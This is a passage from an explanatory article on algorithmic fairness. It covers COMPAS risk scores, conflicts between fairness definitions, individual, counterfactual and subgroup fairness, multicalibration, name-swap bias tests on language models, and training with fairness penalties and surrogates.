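Even if precision and the true positive rate had been identical for the two groups, the false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants. The rest of the gap in false positive rates arose because COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to 72% of the Black defendants who were re-arrested, but only 52% of the white ones. Slightly higher precision for Black defendants offset part of this effect.

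Equal error rates would have shifted the disparity to what COMPAS's risk ratings meant. If its error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, 70% of Black defendants rated higher-risk would have been re-arrested, compared with 59% of white defendants.

ProPublica's later article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* attributed the disparity to how such tests are designed. The headline is too strong, because only the conflict between definitions was inevitable. As Raghavan notes, some of the ProPublica journalists argued that Northpointe could have designed the score to make errors more equal, so putting calibration first was a choice.

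*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's file overstated the two-year re-arrest rate as 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The overstatement affects precision but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### How much the impossibility matters

Few people demand exact equality, and tolerating small differences leaves more options. Chouldechova found that allowing precision to differ slightly between Black and white defendants would make a wide range of error rates possible. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjusted existing models to approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. They did this on the COMPAS data and a census dataset for predicting income, using separate thresholds for each group and some randomisation.

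Jiang and Dobriban report that the loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible for a model that meets the same constraints, but that loss could still be large. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined pretrial release in Broward County and found that fairness constraints could substantially reduce public safety.

Passing every test can also leave people worse off. Suppose the lender adopts a stricter threshold that approves half the repayers and 4% of the non-repayers in each group, or 270 people in A and 178 in B. The gap between the groups is now 0.09 in selection rate and 0.08 in precision, and their error rates are equal, so the lender meets a tolerance of 0.10 on all three definitions, which it did not before. But it refuses half of the people who would repay, and the impact ratio has fallen from 0.76 to 0.66.

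Another response is to apply different definitions at different stages. Raghavan describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that scores can be calibrated within groups while the decisions made from them have equal error rates. This is consistent with the theorem because equal error rates at one threshold do not require equal average scores. The decisions still have unequal precision, and the method relies on a judge or loan officer applying the threshold mechanically.

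A model can also leave some cases to a person. If the lender could identify 400 people in B who would certainly not repay and refer them to a person, half of the remaining 600 would repay, as in A. With equal base rates, the model could satisfy every definition for the people it decided on. But someone would still have to decide about the other 400, and the same equations apply to all 2,000 decisions together.

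Few tasks call for every definition of fairness, which is the best reason not to worry too much that the definitions cannot all hold. A lender or a court usually has better grounds for one definition than for the others.

### The case for demographic parity

Demographic parity is most attractive when the label is untrustworthy and everyone selected benefits. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes an employer that uses past appraisal scores to choose whom to interview. If managers rated one group unfairly, equal true positive rates would equalize interview rates only among the people those managers rated highly. Every candidate in the example is qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so inviting more people from the lower-rated group would not harm those invited.

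A difference in base rates can also be real but unjust, for instance if one group had worse schools. Under equalized odds, that difference would appear in the selection rates. Someone who thinks poor schooling should not hurt applicants' chances has a reason to prefer demographic parity even if the label is accurate.

Authorities sometimes use demographic parity because they have no labels. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when an agency uses profiles to choose people for investigation. They warn that the results are hard to interpret without an estimate of the base rates. Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse.

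Demographic parity is harder to defend when selection can harm the person selected. A loan harms a borrower who defaults, as Weerts and colleagues point out, so lending to more people in group B who cannot repay would be a poor remedy for past injustice. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside for predictions of re-arrest because she finds it difficult to justify there.

### The case for equal error rates

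Equal error rates are easiest to justify when the label is reliable and mistakes harm the people being judged. Bargh and colleagues consider repayment a fairly trustworthy label because it records what borrowers did, unlike past hiring decisions, which record what employers thought. A creditworthy applicant in group B can reasonably object to having a lower chance of approval than a creditworthy applicant in group A. Equal opportunity addresses this objection without requiring the lender to approve people who would default.

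Which error rate matters most depends on what the decision does. If it punishes people, the false positive rate measures how often they suffer without cause. Chouldechova shows that when a higher-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence between two groups, among people who are not re-arrested, is the extra time multiplied by the gap in the groups' false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added a year, then by ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not be re-arrested would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

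If a high score brings help instead, such as support to prevent reoffending, the false negative rate measures how often people who would reoffend don't get that help. White defendants would then be the disadvantaged group, because COMPAS gave a low-risk rating to 48% of the white defendants who were re-arrested. When false positives and false negatives are both serious, as with a preventive treatment that has severe side effects, there is a case for full equalized odds.

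These definitions are only as reliable as the label they use, and re-arrest is a questionable measure of reoffending. Error rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a difference in error rates between groups does not prove that a model applied different standards to them.

### The case for predictive parity and calibration

Calibration matters most when someone reads a score and acts on it. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS scores were miscalibrated by sex. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Kleinberg and colleagues add that miscalibrated scores give decision-makers a reason to consider group membership, which fairness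 rules often aim to prevent.

Predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, can protect borrowers as well as the lender, since a default hurts both. But it does not limit wrongful refusals. A lender that approved only ten people in group B, eight of whom repaid, would match group A's precision while refusing 292 people who would have repaid.

The theorem does not rule out combining calibration with equality in only one of the error rates, but Raghavan cites work by Pleiss and colleagues showing that even compatible definitions can require worse predictions for one group without helping the others. Bargh and colleagues suggest addressing the causes of unequal base rates instead. If 500 people in B would repay, as in A, the lender's current error rates would give B a selection rate of 0.50 and a precision of 0.80, and the lender would satisfy all three definitions without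 changing its model.

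## Definitions based on individuals, causes and many subgroups

The lender in the running example refuses 60 people in group B who would repay. The definitions so far limit how many such people the lender can refuse, but not which ones. The lender could choose the 60 by drawing lots, or choose only women, without changing any group rate.

Some researchers respond by comparing each person with similar people, while others compare them with an imagined version of themselves in another group. A more modest response keeps the group rates but checks them for a very large number of groups.

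### Similar people, similar decisions

In 2010, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tracking network was sorting website visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", and that Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues worried that such systems could steer minorities towards worse offers. They proposed that any two people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of each outcome, a requirement now known as individual fairness.

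The definition needs a distance d(x, y) between every two people, which is 0 if they are alike in every relevant way and 1 if they are as different as possible. Let M(x) be the probability that the lender approves person x. The condition is

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y.

A Lipschitz condition limits how quickly a person's chances can change as their relevant features change. An ordinary loan threshold violates it because an applicant just above the threshold is certain to get a loan, while a nearly identical applicant just below is certain not to. To satisfy the condition, a lender usually has to decide some cases partly at random.

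Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal have repayment chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1, so approving Ada is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, approving Ben 0.2, and approving Cal −0.4. The table shows the most profitable approval probabilities under different distances.

| Distance between people | Ada | Ben | Cal | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
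| Difference in repayment chance | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| The same, but Ben and Cal count as alike | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Everyone counts as alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Finding these probabilities is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. A solution always exists because giving everyone the same chance satisfies the condition. But each pair of people adds a constraint, so 2,000 applicants require almost two million constraints.

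The last three rows all satisfy individual fairness. Cal's chance of a loan rises from 0.4 to 0.7 only because somebody decided that the difference between Ben and Cal should not count, perhaps because Cal went to a worse school. The formula gives no reason to prefer one distance to another, so whoever chooses the distance decides nearly every moral question about who deserves what.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to rate the similarity of a small sample of pairs of individuals, although no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues report in *Trade-offs Between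 Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) that individual fairness is less common in practice than group fairness because similarity is hard to specify.

Individual fairness can also leave large gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in selection rates it allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the average distance one would have to move one group's members to make their distribution match the other group's. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying, which average 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, the earthmover distance is at least 0.2. The lender could then treat similar people similarly and still have an approval rate 20 percentage points lower in B than in A.

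A hostile advertiser could exploit this. In an example from the same paper, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people outside the minority. An advertiser that shows an insulting message to everyone with a low score drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else, while still treating similar people alike.

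### The same person in another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable arises from other variables and from unobserved background factors.

In one of their examples, a car insurer predicts accidents from the colour of a customer's car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Charging extra for red cars would therefore overcharge members of that group.

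Suppose a driver's liking for red equals aggressiveness in group A, and aggressiveness plus 2 in group B. To check the premium of a driver from B whose liking for red is 5, the insurer would take three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from the data. This driver's aggressiveness must be 3.
2. Change the driver's group from B to A in the equations, leaving aggressiveness at 3.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The driver's liking for red is now 3.

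A premium based on liking for red is unfair because it would change between the real and the imagined world, while one based on aggressiveness would stay the same. The insurer needs to know the driver's group to work out how aggressive the driver is, so deleting the protected attribute would make the premium less fair.

In symbols, let X be a person's other features, and let D with the subscript G←b be the decision after someone sets the group to b in the model. Counterfactual fairness requires

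P(D<sub>G←b</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D<sub>G←a</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a)

for all features x and all groups a and b. The simplest way to enforce it in training is to use only inputs that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly.

Few recorded facts about a person meet that standard when the protected attribute is race. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They assumed that race and sex affected both entrance scores and earlier grades, so they could not use those scores or grades directly. One version of their model estimated a hidden variable called "knowledge". Another used the part of each student's scores and grades that race and sex did not predict. These versions had typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the inputs and 0.894 for one that left out only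 race and sex.

The loss of accuracy is small, but the fairness of both versions depends on the assumption that the hidden quality is independent of race and sex. Under this assumption, every average difference in scores between groups is due to the effects of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot fully test such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents the need for assumptions as a strength, because a causal model at least makes them explicit.

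### What it means to change someone's race

In the equations, changing a driver's race means replacing one value with another, but it is much less clear what this corresponds to in the world. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that many statisticians accept the principle "no causation without manipulation", and that nobody can manipulate a person's race in an experiment.

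Some critics make the deeper objection that ancestry, neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others are part of what it is to belong to a race in a particular society, not simply effects of race. If so, one cannot change a person's race while holding the rest of the person fixed, and there is no fact about what "the same applicant" would have been like as a member of another race.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not. They also point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. These experiments are easier to interpret because they change only how an employer perceives an applicant's race. But they cannot measure how race affected the applicant's schooling, which counterfactual fairness is also meant to cover.

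The philosopher Clinton Castro argues in *Just Machines* that counterfactual fairness tracks only the equal and impartial application of rules, which is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid wrongful bias.

### Allowing some effects of race

Counterfactual fairness forbids all effects of race on a decision, including those some people consider legitimate. Path-specific fairness forbids only the effects along chosen causal paths.

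Nilforoshan and colleagues use the example of college admissions. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and access to test coaching. Preparation and coaching then affect the test score. A college might accept the effect of race on the score through preparation but object to its effect through coaching.

Suppose a college admits applicants who score above a cutoff of 65. An applicant from a disadvantaged group earns 60 points for preparation and has had no coaching, which would add 10. To test for path-specific fairness, the college calculates the score the applicant would have if a change of race affected only coaching. Preparation stays at 60 and the score rises to 70. The decision changes from rejection to admission, so the rule fails the test.

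The general condition is

E[D<sub>Π, G←b</sub> | W] = E[D | W],

where Π is the set of forbidden paths, W is the information used to compare applicants, and E is an average. In words: among applicants with the same W, changing race along the forbidden paths must not change the share admitted.

### Policies that are worse on every stated aim

Nilforoshan and colleagues then asked what would happen if a college adopted these definitions. They imagined decision-makers who all want more graduates and may also want more diversity, but who disagree about how much diversity matters. They proved that, for almost every possible population, all these decision-makers would prefer some other policy with the same number of places to a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness. "Almost every" is meant in a technical sense, in which exceptions are as rare as points picked at random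 from a square that fall exactly on a given line.

The theorem also covers a causal version of equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. The best policies for these decision-makers rank applicants within each race by their chance of graduating and set a cutoff for each race. With two races, the number of places and the requirement of equal rates among would-be graduates determine both cutoffs. The rates among applicants who would not graduate can then be equal only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

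Counterfactual fairness can require a college to admit applicants by lottery. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, where the college saw only race and test score, the only policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness gave everyone the same chance of admission. The same was true when the college forbade only the coaching path.

The reason is that the applicant with the highest chance of admission might, in the simulation, have had any test score as a member of the other race. This applicant's chance must therefore equal a weighted average of the chances at all those scores. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it equals that maximum. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

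The college can avoid the lottery if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same number of points. It could then set cutoffs that differ by that number. The law-school model that used the unpredicted part of each student's scores relies on this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect it to hold rarely, because race probably affects people's scores differently.

The theorem's only criteria for comparing policies are graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks unequal access to coaching should not affect admission might tolerate fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it. The policies that do better on these criteria also typically need a separate cutoff for each race, which US law would not allow a lender to use. Still, people often defend causal definitions as a way to help disadvantaged groups, and the theorem seriously weakens that defence.

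### Equal by race and by sex, but not for both together

Checking many groups requires neither a similarity measure nor a causal model. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) showed why checking a few groups is not enough. The table below is a less extreme version of its example, with 100 applicants in each combination of race and sex.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
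|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A lender that approves 50% of applicants of each race and each sex satisfies demographic parity on both attributes, even if it approves only 30% of Black women and 70% of white women. Ordinary training can produce such patterns without anyone intending to hide them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods of reducing bias often satisfy constraints on single attributes while leaving substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

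Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 of them. Nor can a fairness rule protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group that consists of exactly the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect every group that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. For each such group g, they require

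(share of people in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ ε.

For Black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. A similar formula compares false positive rates, using the share of people who belong to g and have a negative label.

Like the size-weighted average of gaps, this formula gives small groups little protection. If everyone in a group that made up 1% of applicants were refused, the formula would give only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. The weighting is used partly because apparent gaps in small groups are often noise, as Ferrara warns.

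### The auditor and the learner

To enforce the condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a model that makes as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the auditor adds a charge for that gap to the learner's objective.
4. The learner trains another model under the new charges, and the auditor examines the mixture of all the models so far.

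The result is a random mixture of models, so the lender would pick one at random for each applicant. The penalties are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for training with a hard fairness constraint.

The auditor can try to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone, instead of checking the groups one at a time. In the table, guessing "approved" for Black men and white women and "refused" for everyone else is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores race and sex. If the auditor predicts better than that second guess, some subgroup has an unusual selection rate, and the prediction rule identifies it.

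Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can always find a violation of subgroup fairness when one exists. In practice, the auditor uses ordinary learning methods that usually work but can miss violations, so an audit that finds none is evidence of subgroup fairness but not proof.

They tested the procedure on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups from 18 attributes, mostly related to race. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The learner's error rate was about 12% when it allowed a weighted gap of 0.025, which could mean a 10-point difference in false positive rates for a subgroup containing a quarter of all communities. The error rate was about 21% when the auditor could find no gap at all. Eliminating the measured unfairness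 therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over always predicting low crime. Both error rates come from the communities used in training, so they do not show how well the result would hold elsewhere.

### Calibration for many subgroups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to scores in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried that a lender might put little effort into predicting repayment in a poor community and give everyone there the same low score. Suppose 30 of the community's 100 members would repay and the lender gives all 100 a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated for the community, but the lender might refuse everyone. If 20 members have steady jobs and 18 of them would repay, the score is far too low for those 20.

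Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate within every group in a large collection C, whose groups may overlap:

|share with a positive label among members of g who score s − s| ≤ ε, for every group g in C and every score s.

If C includes community members with steady jobs, the lender has to raise their scores to about 0.9. It also has to lower the scores of the other 80 members, 12 of whom would repay, to about 0.15.

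A program can achieve multicalibration by repeated correction. It looks for a group and a score where the prediction is off by more than ε, moves those scores to match the outcomes, and searches again. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any existing set of scores can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. Searching for errors in a rich collection of groups is computationally hard in the worst case, as it is for the auditor.

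Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because it requires only better predictions, not equal selection rates or error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain on ten days in one city and a 20% chance on ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was excellent, but it gave the first city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the second city's. Nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny, so the difference is not a sign of discrimination. They also say that multicalibration addresses only discrimination that arises in learning from the data. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, multicalibrated predictions of re-arrest will reproduce the difference.

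Companies have a commercial reason to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Users choose which features to protect, and the program finds the groups where predictions are wrong. It significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models in live experiments. On another internal platform, it reduced a standard measure of prediction loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These results show that multicalibration is practical on a large scale, but they measure the quality of predictions, not whether people in disadvantaged groups received better decisions.

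### Swapping names in prompts

Language models make it easy to run the experiment that hiring researchers run with job applications. A tester keeps a prompt fixed, changes the name or the word for a group, and compares the answers. If R is the interest rate that a model recommends, the average effect is

average over all prompts of (R with a name from group a − R with a name from group b).

The test needs no labels and no theory of how race affects education. One variation replaces an explicit mention of race with a proxy, as the AI lending study mentioned earlier did with university names.

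As with average prediction errors, effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Counting changed answers would reveal this, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester has to rerun the unchanged prompts for comparison. Names can suggest age or social class as well as race.

Even a perfect result would show only that the name does not affect the model's output. If past discrimination lowered an applicant's income, both versions of the prompt contain the same low income.

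### When the answer should depend on the group

A swap test assumes that a model's answer should stay the same when the group changes, which is not always true. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that gives the same answer for both sexes would pass a swap test but be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one, so a model that rates the two insults as equally harmful may be wrong.

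Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to measure what they call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where that is appropriate. They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness and that existing methods of reducing bias can weaken it. They also distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. A tester can check an answer about military service against the law, but scoring an answer about insults requires a moral judgement.

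Models may perform badly on such questions even when they know the relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. The study asked models to identify relevant differences between the groups before deciding. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision directly, which suggests that the models already had at least some of the necessary knowledge. But asking a model to look for differences also implies that some exist, so the method needs testing on questions where equal treatment is correct.

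Group definitions are hard to apply to general-purpose models, partly because of difference awareness and partly because a selection rate requires a favourable decision, a defined set of applicants and a known group for each applicant. A lender has the first two and can at least estimate the third. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains laws and summarises medical records has no single favourable decision, and it usually has no data on its users' race. It also writes about groups, so it can treat its users equally and still describe some groups unfairly. A tester can measure selection rates for one narrow task, such as choosing 100 résumés from 1,000, but equal rates there would not guarantee equal rates with a different prompt, set of applicants or task.

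## Training with a fairness penalty

Once a lender has chosen a fairness definition, the simplest way to act on it is to add the discrimination statistic to the loss, so that training tries to reduce both. Training then looks for the model f that minimises

L(f) + c × g(f),

where L(f) is the average loss, g(f) is the discrimination statistic and c is a weight that someone fixes in advance. With c = 0, this is ordinary training. With c = 1, it is worth adding up to 0.01 to the average loss to make the gap 0.01 smaller.

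A larger weight c usually brings the groups closer together. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that, for a lender choosing thresholds, the best policy moves from the most profitable one at c = 0 towards exact equality as c grows. The effect is rarely proportional to the weight. For one penalty on numeric predictions, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows that the remaining gap between two matched people from different groups is the original gap divided by 1 + ck, where k is a positive number that depends on the pair. If k is 1, a gap of 0.20 falls to 0.10 at c = 1 and 0.02 at c = 9, but never reaches zero.

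### Why selection rates cannot guide training

Most training programs use gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the model, the program calculates how quickly the objective would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient. The program then changes each number by a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.

A selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the threshold, so its slope is zero everywhere except at these jumps, where it is undefined. A penalty on the gap in selection rates would therefore give the program no direction in which to adjust the model.

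Another difficulty, which Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness Constraints*, is that these rates are not convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any low point of a convex function is the lowest point overall, but a program minimising a non-convex function can get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

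Developers therefore train with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the rate. The simplest one replaces each group's selection rate with the group's average score.

### One step on the lending example

Suppose the lender's model has a single feature, whether an applicant's credit record is strong or weak. It gives a score u to strong records and v to weak ones. In group A, 500 of the 1,000 applicants have strong records, and in group B, 380 do. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

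Ordinary training with squared loss sets u to 0.727 and v to 0.143, the repayment rates for each kind of record. The gap in average scores is

(0.50u + 0.50v) − (0.38u + 0.62v) = 0.12 × (u − v) = 0.070.

With c = 1, the program now minimizes the loss plus this gap. The loss starts at its minimum, so its slopes are zero and only the penalty affects the first step. The penalty's slope is 0.12 for u and −0.12 for v. With a step size of 0.5, the program lowers u by 0.06 to 0.667 and raises v by 0.06 to 0.203. The gap in average scores falls to 0.056, and the average loss rises from 0.156 to 0.159.

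Nobody's decision has changed, because strong records still score above 0.5 and weak ones below. The gap in selection rates is therefore still 0.12. At the next step, the slope of the loss partly cancels the slope of the penalty, and the scores eventually settle at 0.59 and 0.25. The table shows where they settle for other weights.

| Weight c | Score for strong records | Score for weak records | Gap in average scores | Gap in selection rates | Correct decisions |
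|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.12 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 80% |
| 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0 | 60% |
| 2.4 or more | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The surrogate improves steadily, but the gap in selection rates stays the same until c is about 1.67. The gap then disappears because the lender refuses everybody. A model with more features would have more options, but the table shows how much a surrogate can differ from the rate it replaces.

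### Covariance, mutual information and adversaries

Zafar and colleagues use the covariance between the protected attribute and an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, which is the line between approval and refusal. Let z be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, let z̄ be the average of z, and let d be the distance, positive for approved applicants and negative for refused ones. With N applicants, the covariance is

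(1/N) × the sum of (z − z̄) × d over all applicants.

The covariance is positive if members of group A tend to be further on the approval side of the decision boundary. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance, but it can also serve as a penalty. Its main advantage is that limiting it keeps the training problem convex for a linear model.

Covariance is closely related to the average-score surrogate. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that it is proportional to the gap between the groups' average distances. For two groups of equal size, it is a quarter of that gap, so if the distance is the score minus 0.5, the lender's covariance before any penalty is about 0.018. That number is hard to interpret, and Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018) object in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*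 that covariance has no clear meaning in terms of probabilities.

Mutual information does have such a meaning. It measures how much knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group:

the sum, over every decision D and group G, of P(D, G) × log[P(D, G) / (P(D) × P(G))].

The mutual information between the lender's decisions and the group is about 0.011 bits. One bit would mean that the decisions reveal the group with certainty, and zero would mean that selection rates are equal. The prejudice remover, a 2012 method, adds a penalty of this kind to the loss. Goel and colleagues note that the penalty is not convex and that training is slow, partly because the method fits separate parameters for each group. Training also needs a smooth version of the formula. If that version uses average scores instead of selection rates, zero mutual information again means only that the groups' average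 scores match.

*MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the mutual-information approach to combinations of protected attributes and to decisions with more than two outcomes. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) uses a correlation-based penalty when group membership isn't recorded and has to be estimated from other features.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replace the formula with a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess a person's group from the first model's prediction. The two models train together. The adversary learns to guess better, while the first model learns to predict the label and make the adversary's guesses worse. In its simplest form, the first model minimises

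its own loss − c × the adversary's loss.

An adversary that predicts group from the lender's scores would predict A for strong records and B for weak ones. It would be correct for 500 people in A and 620 in B, or 56% of the time. With c = 1.6 in the table, the two groups' average scores are only 0.023 apart, but the adversary would still be correct 56% of the time because strong and weak records still get different scores. Its accuracy would fall to chance only if everyone had the same score.

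An adversary trained to guess the group from the scores can detect differences that averages miss. If it estimates the probability of each group as well as possible, using the scores lowers its log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, by the mutual information between the scores and the groups. In practice, the adversary may be too weak or trained too briefly, so its failure to guess the group is only limited evidence that the scores don't reveal the group.

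### A small surrogate with a large gap

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not guarantee equal selection rates. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed how badly covariance and similar linear surrogates can fail. They trained models on several datasets with the surrogate constrained to zero, then measured the surrogate and the actual gap on new data.

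The CelebA dataset describes photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict who is smiling. Without any fairness condition, a linear model had a gap of 0.25 between men and women. With Zafar and colleagues' condition, the surrogate was only 0.02, but the gap was still 0.21. On the Adult dataset, which concerns income, a more flexible model trained with the condition had a surrogate of 0.02 and a gap of 0.20, compared with a gap of 0.21 without it. A linear model reached a gap of zero on Adult, but only by making the same prediction for everyone, much as the lender does at high weights.

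Lohaus and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, adding the same amount to everyone's score does not change a linear surrogate, but it can change who is approved. In the lending table, adding 0.1 to both scores at c = 2 would leave the gap in average scores at 0.012, but applicants with strong records would then score 0.55, so the lender would approve them again and the gap in selection rates would return to 0.12.

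Second, a flexible model can satisfy the surrogate by changing a few extreme values. Suppose the average distance from the boundary is 0.2 lower in B than in A. The model can close this gap by moving ten of B's 1,000 applicants 20 units further into the approval side. If the lender was already approving those ten, no decision changes. Yao and colleagues found that in models trained on Adult and on the COMPAS data, more than 5% of people were unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side.

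Bounded surrogates limit the influence of extreme scores. One is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−wt)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Here t is the score minus the threshold, and w controls the steepness. An applicant who scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 counts as 0.525 of an approval if w is 1, and as 0.993 if w is 50. If every applicant's value is within γ of the actual decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), each group's average is within γ of its selection rate, so the actual gap between two groups can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ.

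The evidence supports steep, bounded surrogates. On three datasets, Yao and colleagues obtained smaller gaps with an adjustable sigmoid than with unbounded surrogates. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) set limits on the ratio of selection rates. Their trained models fell well short of the requested ratio with an ordinary sigmoid but closely matched it with one 50 times as steep.

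A very steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the threshold, which in principle brings back the original problem with gradients. Yao and colleagues warn that this makes training harder, but Khatti and colleagues did not find it a problem with their training method.

A developer can also keep a crude surrogate in training and use the actual gap to choose the weight. Lohaus and colleagues do this in SearchFair. They find one weight that leaves the first group ahead and another that puts the second group ahead, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. They proved that the actual gap changes continuously with the weight under certain conditions, including a strongly convex objective, so some weight in the interval must make the gap zero.

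On CelebA, SearchFair reduced the linear model's gap to 0.02, but the error rate rose from 16% to 19%. The linear surrogate was 0.42 for this model and 0.02 for the model with the gap of 0.21. Choosing the model with the lower surrogate would therefore have meant choosing the less fair one.

### The argument over fixed weights

Even a perfect surrogate would leave the problem of choosing c. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong tool when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their most striking argument is a small problem that no weight can solve:

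minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

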